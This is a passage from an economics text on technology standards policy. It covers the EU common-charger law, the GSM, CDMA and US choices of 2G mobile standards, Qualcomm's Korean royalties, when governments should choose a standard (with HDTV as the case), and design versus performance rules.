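Critics' main worry is that the law will freeze the connector. The law lets the Commission update the technical requirements by delegated regulation, which Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to pass. The Commission used this power in 2023, before the rules applied to any device, to update the references to charging specifications. ComReg's *Common Charger Directive (CCD)*, a guide from the Irish communications regulator, lists the resulting regulation.

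This procedure suits new versions of USB-C better than it suits a rival. A company with a better socket cannot sell a phone in the EU if that socket is the phone's only way to charge by cable. It must prove the design in other markets or persuade the Commission without evidence from European sales. The Commission must report by 28 December 2026 on selling cables separately, according to Altium's *After the EU Laptop Charger Deadline, USB-C Becomes the Design Baseline*. It is considering wireless charging and a wider range of devices in separate reviews.

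In October 2026 the government announced that Great Britain would not adopt a common-charger law like the EU's for now. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Common charger for electrical devices* (2024) had asked for evidence on such a law and drawn 104 substantive responses. About 86% of respondents said that any British rules should match the EU's, but 35% thought regulation unnecessary because USB-C had already become the industry's default.

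Britain may be getting most of the benefit of the European mandate without having passed one, so its experience does not show that the European law was unnecessary. Apple, the main holdout among phone makers, switched the iPhone to USB-C in September 2023, eleven months after the Council approved the law, and it sells the same design in Britain. Other manufacturers also have little reason to design a separate phone for the British market.

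## Second-generation mobile phones in Europe, Korea and the United States

In the 1990s mobile phone networks moved from analogue (first-generation) to digital (second-generation, or 2G) transmission. Europe required operators to use one digital standard, GSM. South Korea also required a single standard but picked CDMA, which no operator had yet put into service. The United States let each licence holder choose its own standard. The three policies coexisted for years, so economists could compare subscriber numbers and prices under each.

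### Time division and code division

A mobile network must fit many calls into a limited band of radio frequencies. Analogue networks gave each call its own frequency. Digital networks turn speech into strings of bits, which several callers can send on the same frequency if the receiver can tell their signals apart.

Under time division, callers share a frequency by taking turns. GSM divides its band into 124 frequencies and each frequency into eight time slots of about 0.577 milliseconds, according to Selian's *3G Mobile Licensing Policy*, a case study for the International Telecommunication Union. A phone sends a short burst in its own slot about 217 times a second and stays silent during the other seven slots. The gaps are too short for a listener to notice. The whole band has 124 × 8 = 992 slots, a few of which carry control signals rather than calls.

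Under code division, all phones transmit at once across the same wide band, and each multiplies its signal by its own code. Suppose caller 1 has the code (1, 1) and wants to send the bit +1, while caller 2 has the code (1, −1) and wants to send −1.

| | First instant | Second instant |
|---|---|---|
| Caller 1 transmits | 1 | 1 |
| Caller 2 transmits | −1 | 1 |
| Sum that reaches the mast | 0 | 2 |

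The mast receives only the sum. To recover caller 1's bit, the mast's equipment multiplies the sum by caller 1's code, term by term, and averages the results: (0 × 1 + 2 × 1)/2 = 1. With caller 2's code, the result is (0 × 1 − 2 × 1)/2 = −1. Both bits are correct even though the signals overlapped completely. Real codes are much longer and separate dozens of callers. Each phone must also keep adjusting its power, or a caller beside the mast would drown out callers further away.

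According to Selian's figures, CDMA could carry 10 to 15 times as many calls as the American analogue system in the same spectrum, and more than three times as many as time division. GSM and a separate American standard, which the industry called TDMA, both used time division.

### Europe agrees on GSM

Europe's analogue networks were mostly incompatible, so a phone bought in one country often did not work in another. According to accounts cited in Toivanen's *Choosing Standards* (2004), France and Germany were reluctant to adopt the Scandinavian analogue system because each wanted one that its own firms could dominate. Attempts at a common standard failed, and in 1985 each country adopted its own.

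In 1982 CEPT, the conference of European postal and telephone administrations, set up a working group called the Groupe Spécial Mobile to write a common digital standard, which became known by the group's initials, GSM. After field trials in 1986, the group chose time division. A dispute then broke out over the width of each radio channel. French and German manufacturers had invested in wide channels, while Ericsson and Nokia had invested in narrow ones, and governments backed their own firms. By February 1987 only France and Germany still wanted wide channels, but CEPT required unanimity, so they could block a decision. National governments ended the dispute with a bargain, and GSM became a narrow-band system.

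The legal basis was the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987). According to CEPT, it required member states to reserve two strips of the 900 MHz band for the new system by 1 January 1991. In September 1987 network operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum of understanding that committed them to introduce GSM by a set date. As in the coordination game between two firms, each operator then had good reason to expect the others to build GSM networks too. Manufacturers could also count on a market large enough to repay the cost of designing GSM phones. National regulators then made GSM a condition of operators' licences.

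The launch was still delayed. Finland's first network opened in 1991, but most others opened in 1992 or later, partly because Europe had no procedure for approving handsets and needed nearly a year to test them. In June 1992, Telecom Finland and Britain's Vodafone made the first agreement that let customers use their phones on a foreign network. By the end of 1993, GSM had more than a million users.

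When European governments adopted the common standard, they also began to license competing operators in markets that state monopolies had controlled. Selian credits both changes for the boom in mobile phones. Their effects are hard to separate because nearly every European country made both changes.

### The United States lets operators choose

In the analogue era, the United States was the country with a single standard, AMPS, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, approved for everybody. The launch was still slow. Toivanen dates the choice to 1977 and the first service to 1983, and blames regulatory delays for the gap.

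The FCC took the opposite approach for digital phones. It released new spectrum in 1994 and began auctioning licences that December. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, explain that the winners could use any of the recognised digital standards, and that holders of old analogue licences could also convert their spectrum to digital. Cabral and Salant (2009), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, count four systems that at one point covered almost the whole country: GSM, TDMA, CDMA and iDEN, a time-division system for narrow bands of spectrum that trunked radio services had used.

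The four systems were incompatible, but their customers could call each other because the networks exchanged calls under standard interconnection rules. This gateway removed the worst effect of incompatibility at little cost, but customers who moved to a network with a different system needed a new phone, and a phone worked away from home only where some operator ran the same system. North America was also slow to change to digital. In 1999, 60% of its mobile subscribers were still on AMPS or other older systems, while GSM had 89% of Europe's subscribers.

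### Korea backs an untested system

Korean demand for mobile phones rose quickly after the 1988 Seoul Olympics, when the government lifted restrictions it had imposed for national security. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory, argued for CDMA after first planning to use time division. *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era*, ETRI's own history of the project, gives two reasons for the change. ETRI expected more subscribers than a time-division network could hold. European and American firms were also close to selling time-division equipment, so Korean manufacturers would have started behind them and depended on their technology.

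In May 1991 ETRI signed a joint development agreement with Qualcomm, a small American company that had built a CDMA test system. Korean engineers and academics objected that nobody had run CDMA on a working network. Korean companies preferred GSM, and the Ministry of Commerce and Industry wanted the country's second mobile operator to use TDMA. The Ministry of Communication responded by bringing the target date for commercial CDMA service forward by two years, to 1995.

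Korea Information Society's *Another Chapter in Korea's Relationship with Qualcomm* (2010) dates the government's choice of CDMA to 1993. ETRI's prototype did not carry its first call until April 1994. The government confirmed CDMA as the national standard a month later, and commercial service began in 1996.

The government therefore committed itself to CDMA before it had a working Korean system. It had some basis for the choice, because engineers could estimate how many calls would fit into a band. It was much harder to predict whether foreign operators would also buy CDMA, and Korea's hopes for exports depended on that.

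### What the diffusion studies found

Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, compared 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. They assumed that phone ownership follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the market fills up. If y is the number of subscribers and y* the number the country will eventually have, the curve becomes a straight line:

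log(y / (y* − y)) = a + b·t

Here t is the year, a reflects how early the country started and b is the speed of growth. Gruber and Verboven set y* at 45% of the population, which now looks very low, but other values gave similar results. They estimated how b changed when a country had competing systems, allowing for income, the fixed telephone network and competition between operators in some versions of the analysis.

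In the more detailed estimates, competing analogue systems lowered b by 0.06 to 0.07 a year. If the market is still far from full, a country whose b is 0.065 lower would have about half as many subscribers after ten years as it would otherwise have had. One of the other versions showed no effect. The estimates for digital systems were also negative, but far too imprecise to be useful. Only eight countries had competing digital systems by 1997, and the American ones were barely two years old.

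Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, studied only digital phones. Their main estimates used data from 25 industrialised countries for 1991 to 2000. They analysed the launch date, the price of calls and the spread of phones together, because each affects the others. In their preferred estimate, among countries that had not yet launched, those with a single standard were about 12 times as likely to launch in a given year as those without one. Two alternative estimates were about 4 and about 27 times, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size.

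They also found that phones spread faster under a single standard, but that calls cost more. They explain the price difference by saying that rival systems compete harder for early customers, who would need a new phone to switch later. The estimated sizes of both effects are not believable. Taken literally, the price estimate means that a single standard made calls hundreds of thousands of times more expensive, so the study shows at most the direction of each effect. Nokia, which made GSM equipment, partly funded the research.

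Gandal and colleagues doubted that a common standard mattered much to callers. They argued that if networks connect and each covers the whole country, a customer can reach everybody whatever system the phone uses. Their published article has no statistical test and leaves the question to later research. An earlier draft, *Standardization versus Coverage in Wireless Telephone Networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2001), which they marked as preliminary, did include a test. It covered 25 developed countries from 1994 to 1999 and allowed for price, income and population. Countries with several digital standards had, if anything, slightly more subscribers. The test is weak evidence because the published version omits it.

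### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about launch dates. Most of Europe's first digital networks opened from 1992, while the FCC did not finish its first auction until March 1995. If subscriber numbers double every year in both places, a three-year head start gives Europe eight times as many subscribers per head at any given date, even if the common standard does nothing for growth. Gandal and colleagues' draft attributes Europe's early lead to this head start, but Koski and Kretschmer count an early launch as one of the benefits of a single standard.

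Each view is partly right. Europe's operators had a launch date because they had agreed on a system. But America's delay was at least partly due to the late release of spectrum. The FCC could have held its auctions in 1991 and still let the winners choose their systems, so letting them choose does not explain the whole gap.

Sample selection is another difficulty. A country without a digital network has no digital subscribers to count, so it enters a study of diffusion only after it launches. If a common standard encourages some unpromising countries to launch early, their slow growth lowers the average for countries with a single standard and hides the benefit. Koski and Kretschmer corrected for this by first estimating each country's chance of having launched. They found a significant effect of a single standard on diffusion only with this correction. A result that depends so heavily on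 one adjustment, in a sample of 25 countries, needs confirmation from other data.

The United States, Canada and Mexico let operators choose their systems, and customers there also paid to receive calls during most of these years, which discouraged people from owning a mobile phone. Koski and Kretschmer allowed for fixed differences between countries but could not estimate the effect of this charge separately. Because so few countries allowed competing systems, a study can easily mistake the effect of a billing rule for the effect of a standards policy.

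Europe's agreement probably brought digital phones to market sooner, and competing analogue systems probably slowed adoption. Nobody has convincingly shown that competing digital systems also slowed adoption once the networks were connected.

### A shared standard and the next invention

Subscriber counts also don't measure how a common standard affects research. Cabral and Salant built a model of two firms that can each try to move from an old technology to a better one. In each period, the firms decide whether to agree on a common standard, and then each chooses how much to spend on research. Spending more raises the chance of success. Both firms share any improvement if they have a common standard, but if they have separate standards, a firm that succeeds alone can bargain from a stronger position before the two agree to use its design.

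Suppose, in a simplified version with a single round of research, that the new technology is worth $100 million to each firm if they share it equally, and that a chance p of inventing it costs a firm $50 million × p². Under a common standard, a firm's success matters only if the other firm fails, so its expected return on success is $100 million × (1 − q), where q is the other firm's chance. The marginal cost of raising its own chance is $100 million × p. If the firms are alike, return and marginal cost are equal when p and q are both 0.5. Each firm does too little research because it can free-ride on the other's.

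Now suppose the firms keep separate standards. If only one succeeds, it gets $120 million and its rival gets $80 million. If both succeed, each gets $100 million. Success therefore adds $120 million (120 − 0) to a firm's payoff when its rival fails and $20 million (100 − 80) when its rival succeeds, so the expected return is 120 × (1 − p) + 20 × p. This equals the cost, 100 × p, at p = 0.6. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a split of $180 million and $20 million.

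| | Common standard | Separate, split of 120 and 80 | Separate, split of 180 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's chance of success | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 75% | 84% | 99% |
| Research cost per firm | $12.5 million | $18 million | $40.5 million |
| Expected gain per firm after research costs | $62.5 million | $66 million | $58.5 million |

With the moderate split, the firms do better by staying separate until one of them succeeds, as long as incompatibility costs each less than $3.5 million in the meantime. A government that imposed a common standard at the start would make them poorer and the invention less likely. With the extreme split, each firm spends so much trying to beat the other that both would prefer a common standard, although imposing one would still slow the invention.

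Cabral and Salant show that consumers can gain from separate standards too, provided incompatibility raises prices only a little. They concede that a mandate may be better for consumers when incompatibility raises prices a lot. They also assume that firms with a common standard share every improvement, but real firms can patent their contributions and charge for them. GSM's manufacturers owned patents, so free-riding was probably weaker in practice than in the model.

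Cabral and Salant had in mind third-generation (3G) networks, which were meant to carry data as well as calls. Both main 3G systems used code division. One, CDMA2000, was an upgrade of the system that Korean and some American operators already ran. European manufacturers backed the other, WCDMA, which was incompatible with both CDMA2000 and GSM. Europe's standards institute gave members votes in proportion to their European sales, which favored Nokia and Ericsson and left Qualcomm with almost no say.

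European countries therefore spent the 1990s on time division and then built their next networks on the rival method, which they could do because operators in Korea and the United States had shown that it worked. If every country had followed Europe in 1987, Qualcomm would have had nowhere to sell its system. Gruber and Verboven cite a similar view from the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, who thought that the American approach may have slowed the spread of phones but gave CDMA a chance to develop.

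At first the upgrade path mattered more than how widely GSM was used. By January 2003 CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers and WCDMA about 160,000, according to Gandal and colleagues. No operator in the European Union had launched WCDMA by the official deadline, the end of 2002. WCDMA later became the more widely used system as GSM operators around the world adopted it. Europe was also slow to release the old spectrum, keeping the 900 MHz band for GSM until the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/114/EC* (2009) opened it to 3G and other systems, 22 years after the original directive.

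### Korea's exports and Korea's royalties

ETRI credits CDMA with turning Korea from an importer of mobile equipment into an exporter. Domestic brands made up most of the million phones sold in Korea by the end of 1996, and Samsung and LG became major manufacturers. But ETRI is not a neutral judge of its own project, and its larger claims are too broad. For example, it links CDMA to an information technology industry that makes up over 30% of Korea's exports, but that industry includes semiconductors and much else that CDMA did not create. At the end of 2000, GSM had 440 million of the world's 637 million digital subscribers and CDMA had 82 million, so the Korean firms could not have grown as they did without also making GSM phones. The mandate gave them a protected start in a home market where Nokia and Ericsson had no lead.

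Qualcomm held most of the patents, and Korean manufacturers had to pay royalties to use them. Fierce Wireless' *South Korea's CDMA phone royalties reach $2.63B* reports a Ministry of Information and Communication count of about $2.63 billion over ten years, with a peak of $565.7 million in 2004. The royalty was 5.25% of the factory price for phones sold in Korea and 5.75% for exports. If those rates applied throughout, the manufacturers sold $46 billion to $50 billion worth of phones.

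Royalties on that scale did not cancel out the gains from a new industry, but they took a large share of the profit. A manufacturer that earned 10% on each phone after paying Qualcomm would have earned about 50% more without the royalty. The full $2.63 billion overstates the cost of choosing CDMA, because with GSM, Korean firms would also have had to pay patent owners or trade patents with them.

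Korea may have paid more for CDMA than it had to, because the government adopted the technology before Qualcomm promised to license its patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. By then, a threat to use GSM instead was no longer very credible. Texas Instruments and Broadcom, which could make CDMA chips but had failed to break into the Korean market, complained about Qualcomm to the Korea Fair Trade Commission in 2006. The commission found that Qualcomm charged higher royalties to phone makers that bought chips from its competitors and gave rebates to those that bought mostly from Qualcomm. It fined the company $236 million in 2009. Kim and Yang (2015), in *A Brief Overview of Qualcomm v. Korea Fair Trade Commission*, report that the Seoul High Court upheld most of the decision in 2013.

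A larger case followed in 2016, when the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined Qualcomm 1.03 trillion won, then worth $854 million. According to the commission's *Strict Sanctions on Qualcomm's Abuse of Cellular SEPs* (2016), Qualcomm had refused to license essential patents to rival chip makers, or had restricted those licences. It had also threatened to cut off phone manufacturers' chip supplies to make them accept its patent terms, and had made them license their own patents to it for free. Toh (2016), in *Why South Korea Just Hit Qualcomm with a Record $854 Million Fine*, called the fine the largest the country had ever levied and reported that Qualcomm would challenge it in court. The Supreme Court upheld the fine in April 2023 but threw out four of the commission's ten corrective orders, according to KED Global's *S.Korean supreme court upholds $800 mn fine against Qualcomm* (2023).

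The later case was only partly a consequence of the choice Korea made in 1993. Qualcomm held at least 90% of the essential patents for CDMA, but it also held 27% of those for WCDMA and 16% of those for LTE, the fourth-generation system, so any country with a phone industry would have had to deal with the company by then. Korea was unusual in having required the use of one company's patents when that company was small and needed a customer.

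Korea's next attempt to set the direction of mobile technology failed, but the government responded well. ETRI spent three years on its own 3G system, and international standards bodies did not adopt it. ETRI's *Ushering in the Third Generation* reports that in February 1999 the ministry announced it would stop supporting the development of complete systems. The American government had taken much longer to give up on its breeder reactor. While developing its own system, ETRI had also been studying WCDMA, and it managed to get some Korean patents into the international 3G standards.

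### Who gained and who paid

In Europe, GSM most clearly benefited travellers, who could use one phone across the continent, and the manufacturers that had helped write the standard. Nokia and Ericsson could spread their development costs over a large market, first in Europe and then in the many other countries that adopted GSM. Callers got digital service early but may have paid more than they would have if rival systems had competed. Qualcomm and its suppliers could not sell 2G networks in Europe.

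American callers probably benefited from fiercer price competition, and CDMA customers had better data services than GSM offered, but their phones were tied to one type of network. The operators that chose TDMA became orphans, the term for users or firms left with equipment for a variant that lost. TDMA had 64 million subscribers at the end of 2000, but its American operators soon began to build GSM networks alongside it and move their customers to them. Much of the benefit of the American policy went to the European and Asian operators that used code division for 3G without having paid to test it.

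In Korea the large phone manufacturers gained most, and Qualcomm gained a customer that still supplied about a fifth of its revenue in the mid-2010s. Korean chip makers did badly. Eonex, the country's only small or medium-sized maker of modem chips, left the market in 2009, and the Fair Trade Commission listed it among the firms that Qualcomm's practices had harmed. Koreans who travelled to Europe could not use their CDMA phones there.

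Most governments faced an easier decision than these three. By 1997, 79 of the 87 countries with digital networks had chosen a single system, according to Gruber and Verboven. Many decided after GSM was working in Europe, when they could compare real networks and buy phones from several manufacturers. Europe had to choose in 1987 and Korea in 1993, before anyone could do that.

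## When to choose: the blind giant's quandary

A government that chooses early, as Europe did with GSM, knows little about the rival designs, but if it waits, one of them may already dominate the market. Paul David described this difficulty in a 1986 working paper, *Narrow Windows, Blind Giants, and Angry Orphans*, and returned to it in a 1987 book chapter, *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age*.

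The narrow window is the period before lock-in, when a government can still change the outcome at moderate cost. During this period the government is a blind giant. Its purchases and rules have great influence because few people have committed to a variant, but officials have little evidence for choosing one because few people have used them. The angry orphans are the users of the losing variant, who may demand compensation or protection.

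These difficulties have a common cause. With each sale, the government learns a little more about what users want, but the sale also adds to one variant's lead and, if that variant later loses, creates another orphan.

David suggested in 1987 that public policy could "try to delay the market from committing" (quoted in Cabral and Kretschmer). This was nearly the opposite of picking winners, which critics often assumed anyone who believed in lock-in must want governments to do. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) recommended keeping options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like. He thought governments should concentrate on improving the information available before anyone makes a commitment that is hard to reverse. He accepted that waiting hurts people who could have used the technology in the meantime, and that the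 right time to stop waiting depends on how fast the information improves.

Governments cannot get some of the information they need before choosing, however much they spend. David points out that the engineers who put the QWERTY keyboard on sale did not foresee touch-typing, and that the makers of Betamax and VHS video recorders did not foresee how much rented films would matter. A ministry could have tested both recorders thoroughly without learning that rentals would be important.

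### What waiting is worth

Suppose one of two variants is worth 90 and the other 50, but nobody yet knows which. A government that chooses now gets 70 on average. Waiting a year for test results reduces the value by 5, because people put off using the technology, but the government can then pick the better variant and get 85. However, the market may settle on a variant during that year. If it is equally likely to settle on either, the result is worth 70 on average, minus 5 for the delay and, say, 10 for the losses of people left with the other variant, which leaves 55.

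If w is the probability that the market settles first, waiting is worth

85(1 − w) + 55w = 85 − 30w.

Waiting is worth more than 70 only if w is below one half. It is worth 79 when w is 0.2 but 61 when w is 0.8, in which case the government should choose at once.

The answer also depends on how costly the delay is and how good the tests are:

| Situation | Value of waiting | Wait if w is below |
|---|---|---|
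| As above | 85 − 30w | 1/2 |
| Delay costs 14 instead of 5 | 76 − 30w | 1/5 |
| Tests identify the better variant only three times in four | 75 − 20w | 1/4 |

A government can sometimes reduce the risk of waiting if it controls a licence that every variant needs, or if it can announce a decision date that buyers and manufacturers will believe. Waiting is riskier for a ministry that has neither power.

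### Backing the leader or the laggard

Cabral and Kretschmer extended Arthur's model to ask which variant a government should support once a contest is under way. In their version, the better of the two variants is the one most buyers prefer. The government does not know which one that is, but sales so far give it a clue. It can intervene once, by directing the next few purchases to either variant.

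A completely impatient government, which cares only about the technology's current users, should back the leading variant immediately if its lead is large. Suppose 20 people use A, 12 use B, and each new user adds 0.5 to the benefit of each existing user of the same variant. A new user then adds 10 to other people's benefit by choosing A, but only 6 by choosing B.

A completely patient government cares only about future users. It should wait until one variant is about to lock in, and then buy enough of the laggard to halve the gap. Suppose 55% of buyers prefer the better variant, a lead of 9 locks the market in, and A leads by 8. Cabral and Kretschmer's formulas give these chances that the better variant eventually wins:

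| Government's action | A's lead afterwards | Chance that the better variant wins |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 of A | 9 (locked in) | 83% |
| Do nothing | 8 | 86% |
| Buy 4 of B | 4 | 90% |
| Buy 8 of B | 0 | 86% |

Buying one more A ends the contest while there is still a 17% chance that A is the worse variant. Buying four of B gives later buyers time to correct a mistake, and if A really is better, it will probably win anyway. Buying eight of B restores a tie and discards what the earlier sales revealed, so it is no better than not intervening. Acting sooner achieves little, because when A leads by only 2, the best purchase raises the better variant's chance of winning by less than half a percentage point.

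How patient a government should be depends partly on how long the technology is likely to last. Cabral and Kretschmer suggest a long view for colour television in the 1950s, since viewers were likely to use the winning system for decades. Digital audio tape faced rapid replacement, so its existing users deserved more weight. They think a moderately patient government may do best to support neither variant.

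The advice to wait until the last moment would be hard to follow. Officials would have to know how big a lead locks the market in and see sales as they happened, but ministries get such figures months late, when the market may already be locked in. Officials would also have to spend public money on the variant that most buyers had turned down. The more useful lesson is that a government with a long horizon should not hurry to back the leading variant.

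### High-definition television

Japan, Europe and the United States all faced this problem with high-definition television (HDTV), which roughly doubles the number of lines in the picture. Studios, broadcasters and television manufacturers had to adopt compatible equipment before viewers could benefit.

Japan chose first. NHK, its public broadcaster, started work on high-definition television in the late 1960s and began experimental transmissions in 1979. According to *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1992), the basic technology cost NHK about $150 million, and Japanese firms and the government may have spent as much as $1.3 billion in all. The system, Hi-Vision, used satellites and a largely analogue transmission format called MUSE, and was on the air eight hours a day from November 1991. But Sony's first set cost about $33,000, according to *Digital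 Television in Europe and Japan* (Hart, 1999). By 1993 only 10,000 sets had sold, against a forecast of more than 1.3 million, according to Beltz's *Lessons from the Cutting Edge*, a critique of industrial policy.

In 1986 European delegates blocked a proposal to make NHK's system the world standard for studio production. Most commentators thought they did so mainly to protect European manufacturers. The European Community put $180 million into a rival project, Eureka 95, and Philips and Thomson planned to spend $3.8 billion by 1995. The project's system, HD-MAC, was largely analogue, like NHK's.

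A 1986 European directive required high-powered television satellites to use the MAC family of formats. Beltz describes how broadcasters got around it by using medium-powered satellites, which the directive did not cover and which soon became good enough for television. In 1989 Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television began broadcasting from one in the older PAL format. A year later Sky took over British Satellite Broadcasting, the only commercial broadcaster using MAC.

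The United States decided last. It backed the Japanese standard in 1985 but changed its mind after objections from Europe and from American companies, according to *The Transition to Digital Television in the United States* (Hart, 2010). In 1987 the FCC, the American communications regulator, appointed an advisory committee, which organised a contest. Companies built prototypes, largely at their own expense, and independent laboratories tested them. The FCC had 23 proposals in 1988, but most of their backers withdrew or merged, and six systems remained when testing began in 1991. The tests cost about $15 million.

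Many experts thought an all-digital system was ten years away. In June 1990, just before entries closed, the American company General Instrument proposed one. Within a year every remaining competitor except NHK had developed an all-digital system too. In February 1993 the advisory committee reported that no system was clearly superior and urged the competitors to combine their work. They agreed on 24 May, which avoided a second round of tests and a possible lawsuit from the losers.

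Europe dropped HD-MAC in June 1993. In September of that year, 120 organisations formed a group to write digital standards, and the group's satellite and cable formats soon spread beyond Europe. Japan took longer to change course. In February 1994 Akimasa Egawa, a senior official at the telecommunications ministry, said publicly that Hi-Vision was becoming obsolete. NHK and the manufacturers protested, and he withdrew his proposal for a rapid move to digital. NHK changed its position only after new managers took over in 1997. By then Japanese buyers had bought about 400,000 Hi-Vision sets, so the delay had created many more orphans, or owners of equipment built for an abandoned standard.

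Beltz estimates that taxpayers in Japan and Europe spent between $1 billion and $2 billion on systems that their governments largely abandoned, while American taxpayers spent less than $200 million.

### How much of the American result was luck

Beltz credits competition, with some justification. Farrell and Shapiro thought that if the FCC had chosen a single developer at the start, as Japan did, it would surely not have picked General Instrument. The contest gave an outsider a chance and pushed everyone else to catch up.

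But the FCC had not been waiting for digital television. Part of the delay came from broadcasters, who expected HDTV to raise their costs without bringing in much extra revenue. They asked the FCC to act in 1987, after the FCC had considered giving unused television channels to mobile phones. To protect these broadcasters, the FCC decided that a new system must fit into an ordinary 6 MHz channel, although an uncompressed HDTV signal needs about 30 MHz. Engineers therefore had to compress the signal, which is much easier with digital than with analogue, so the rule helped to push developers towards the better technology. Farrell and Shapiro thought the rule was a mistake, because it kept valuable spectrum from mobile phones and might reduce picture quality.

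The timing was lucky too. General Instrument could easily have missed the deadline, and the FCC might then have chosen a partly analogue system. Farrell and Shapiro also give some of the credit to the fact that the United States chose years after Japan.

Waiting also involved unusually little loss or risk. Few households would have bought a set for $8,000, so viewers lost little from a delay of several years. The market was unlikely to settle on a standard before the FCC did, because the FCC had announced it would set one for broadcasters. Cable and satellite companies had good reason to hold back, since viewers might not buy a set that could not receive ordinary broadcasts. In the calculation above, both w and the cost of delay were low.

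Laboratories could compare the pictures produced by the systems in the contest, but nobody could test what sets would cost to manufacture. Farrell and Shapiro expected this to favour expensive systems. The FCC had already turned its attention away from SuperNTSC, an improvement to existing television that would have added only about $300 to the price of a set.

The case for waiting is much weaker when a government can improve its choice later, so the Hi-Vision episode supports narrower lessons than some writers have drawn from it. Brookings' *Three Lessons from the History of Digital Television for Broadband Policy Development* compares supporters of an all-fibre broadband network to NHK. But an operator can upgrade a fibre line by replacing the equipment at each end, whereas the owner of a Hi-Vision set had no comparable way to turn it into a digital one.

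Although the United States chose late, its changeover was still slow. It planned to switch off analogue broadcasts at the end of 2006 but did so only on 12 June 2009. Hart attributes the last postponement to a shortage of money for coupons that helped people buy converter boxes, which let them keep using their old sets.

### Two cases in which waiting failed

David himself warned in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that delaying a standard to encourage more research can slow the spread of technologies that depend on compatibility. Delay also doesn't prevent the market from adopting a poor standard in the meantime.

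AM stereo radio shows the first of these dangers. Several companies had developed incompatible systems. The FCC chose Magnavox's in 1980 but withdrew the choice after some broadcasters protested and it began to worry about lawsuits from the losing companies. In 1982 it let stations use any of the competing systems. Stations hesitated to buy transmitters for a system that few radios could receive, and manufacturers hesitated to build the radios until more stations used the system. The FCC finally adopted Motorola's system in 1993, after Congress had told it to choose one, but this was too late to make much difference. AM stereo might have disappointed anyway, because FM stations already broadcast music in stereo with less interference.

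The FCC waited in both cases, but with HDTV it was gathering evidence for a decision it had promised to make. It had already compared the AM stereo systems, and it learned little from waiting longer. Farrell and Shapiro think the AM stereo failure was one reason the FCC announced in 1989 that it would set an HDTV standard.

Car-to-car radio went wrong in another way. In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 MHz of spectrum for radios that would let vehicles warn each other of danger, and it later wrote rules for one design, DSRC. A warning is useful only if other cars can receive it, so the first buyers would have gained almost nothing, and manufacturers installed very few radios. In 2016 the American road safety regulator proposed requiring them in new cars, but it never adopted the rule. In 2020 the FCC opened 45 MHz of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses and assigned the remaining 30 MHz to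 a newer system based on mobile phone technology.

The FCC had kept an option open for 21 years, while others could have used much of the spectrum. Losses from waiting add up, even though waiting another year could have seemed reasonable each time because the market was never close to settling on a rival. In the earlier example, perfect information raises the average result from 70 to 90, so it is worth at most 20. If each year of waiting reduces the result by 5, four years cancel the whole gain. A government that decides to wait should therefore set a date for reviewing the decision and say what it expects to have learned by then.

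### Signs that a window is closing

As lock-in approaches, officials may see several signs that they have little time left:

- Buyers who would prefer the trailing variant on its merits start to choose the leader.
- Suppliers of films, software, spare parts or training stop serving the trailing variant.
- Companies commit money to factories, satellites or networks that work with only one variant.
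- Neighbouring systems adopt the leader. New railways, as Puffert notes, nearly always used the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another.
- The subsidy needed to win the next buyer for the trailing variant keeps rising.

A competitor's head start in research does not by itself show that the time to choose a design is running out. In 1989 the American Electronics Association warned that without HDTV the United States would keep losing ground in personal computers and semiconductors, and industry representatives asked for a $1.3 billion programme. Japan had by then worked on HDTV for about twenty years, but households could not yet buy a set and American broadcasters had not committed themselves to any system, so there was still plenty of time to choose. Officials who hear that time is running out should ask for figures on sales and investment, especially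 when the warning comes from companies that want a subsidy.

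## Writing the rule: requiring a result or requiring a design

A government writing a rule can require a particular design (a design mandate) or only a result (a performance standard). Since 1993 American presidents have told federal agencies to prefer performance standards where they can, but agencies still often write design rules. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, suggests this is partly because design rules are easier to enforce, some laws call for them, and firms that sell the required equipment lobby for them.

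Most rules fall somewhere between requiring a result and requiring a design. People at the US Federal Aviation Administration used to say that the purest performance standard was "Be safe", which no inspector could apply. An American court remarked in 1988 that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. Montgomery and colleagues reply that infrared equipment might one day do the job more cheaply, and only the requirement to see in the dark would allow it.

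### Two firms with the same pollution

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and the government wants each to cut 50 tonnes. Each factory can fit a scrubber, which cleans its smoke, or burn a cleaner fuel.

| Cost per tonne cut | Scrubber | Cleaner fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $100 | $40 |
| Firm B | $30 | $90 |

If the government requires scrubbers, Firm A pays $5,000 a year and Firm B pays $1,500, for a total of $6,500. If it requires only the cut in pollution, Firm A switches to cleaner fuel for $2,000 and the total falls to $3,500, with the same amount of pollution. The government could get the same result by ordering a scrubber for one firm and cleaner fuel for the other, but it would need to know each firm's costs, and the firms have good reason to exaggerate them.

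An identical limit for each firm can still waste money. If Firm B's scrubber could remove 80 tonnes at the same cost per tonne, B could make 80 tonnes of the cut for $2,400 and A the other 20 for $800, for a total of $3,200. A government can allow this by letting firms trade their obligations, provided it does not matter where the pollution comes out. It might matter to people who live next to Firm A, because A would make the smaller cut.

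Checking compliance also costs money. An inspector can see in an afternoon whether a factory has a working scrubber, whereas measuring a year's emissions takes instruments and someone to maintain them. In this example, the performance standard without trading saves $3,000 compared with the design mandate, or $1,500 per firm. If measuring emissions costs over $1,500 more per firm than inspecting a scrubber, the design mandate is cheaper overall.

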